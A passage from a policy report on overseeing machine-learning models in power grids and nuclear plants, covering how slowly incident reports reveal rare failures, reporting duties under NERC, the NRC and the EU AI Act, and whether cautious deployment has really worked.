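Even a reliable reporting system would need time to reveal rare failures. Suppose 100 learned relays work for a year and nobody reports a wrong disconnection. If every wrong disconnection would have been reported, the owners could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 per 100 relays a year. If only one in five would have been reported, the limit rises to about 15. The NRC knew of no learned models in reactor protection in 2024, so the absence of reported failures there provides almost no information about how often such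 models would fail.

NERC and the NRC could learn more from incident reports without regulating model accuracy. They could ask on their existing forms whether a software prediction or recommendation contributed to the event, and which version produced it. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty is tied to the AI system and covers failures as well as attacks, but it will apply to few grid or plant models before December 2027, when the high-risk rules take effect for them.

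### Whether cautious deployment has worked

The same evidence can be read more favourably. Owners started with document searches and monitoring, kept people in charge of decisions and left safety functions to conventional equipment. Regulators held trial reviews before companies needed real ones, and engineers measured the errors of critical heat flux models in an open benchmark. FERC's 2026 auditors found the AI tools they saw generally under control. Perhaps no serious incident has come to light because the present rules and the habits that go with them have kept learned models away from places where they could cause one.

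This reading is persuasive for nuclear power. The burden of proof for safety-related software is so high that companies have sensibly looked for benefits in other uses, and plants have still gained useful tools. This happened without a special rule against learned models. Critics who want immediate new rules for low-consequence uses, such as searching technical reports, would struggle to identify any harm those rules would have prevented.

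But the rules have mostly worked here by discouraging applications. Without difficult applications to review, regulators have not shown that they can use the rules to tell a good model from a bad one. Neither trial review resolved this. Research commissioned by ONR found no accepted method for high-consequence uses, and the NRC's exercise left how accurate a model must be to future work.

The favourable reading is weaker for the grid. New York had to ask its utilities what AI they were using, so its regulators could hardly have known whether the utilities were using it cautiously. The strictest CIP rules cover a shrinking share of equipment, and vendors can control many small sites remotely with few reporting duties. If caution comes from the rules, it should be weakest at those sites, where a failure is also least likely to reach a public record.

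Companies may also become less cautious as they gain confidence. ONR's project aimed for a gradual move from low-risk uses to ones with more autonomy and more serious consequences. A US Department of Energy official went further in December 2025, describing a future in which AI helps run nuclear plants, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. A good record with search tools would be poor evidence for letting AI help run a plant, because an engineer can check a search tool's answer before acting on it, while a controller's wrong output may move a valve at once.
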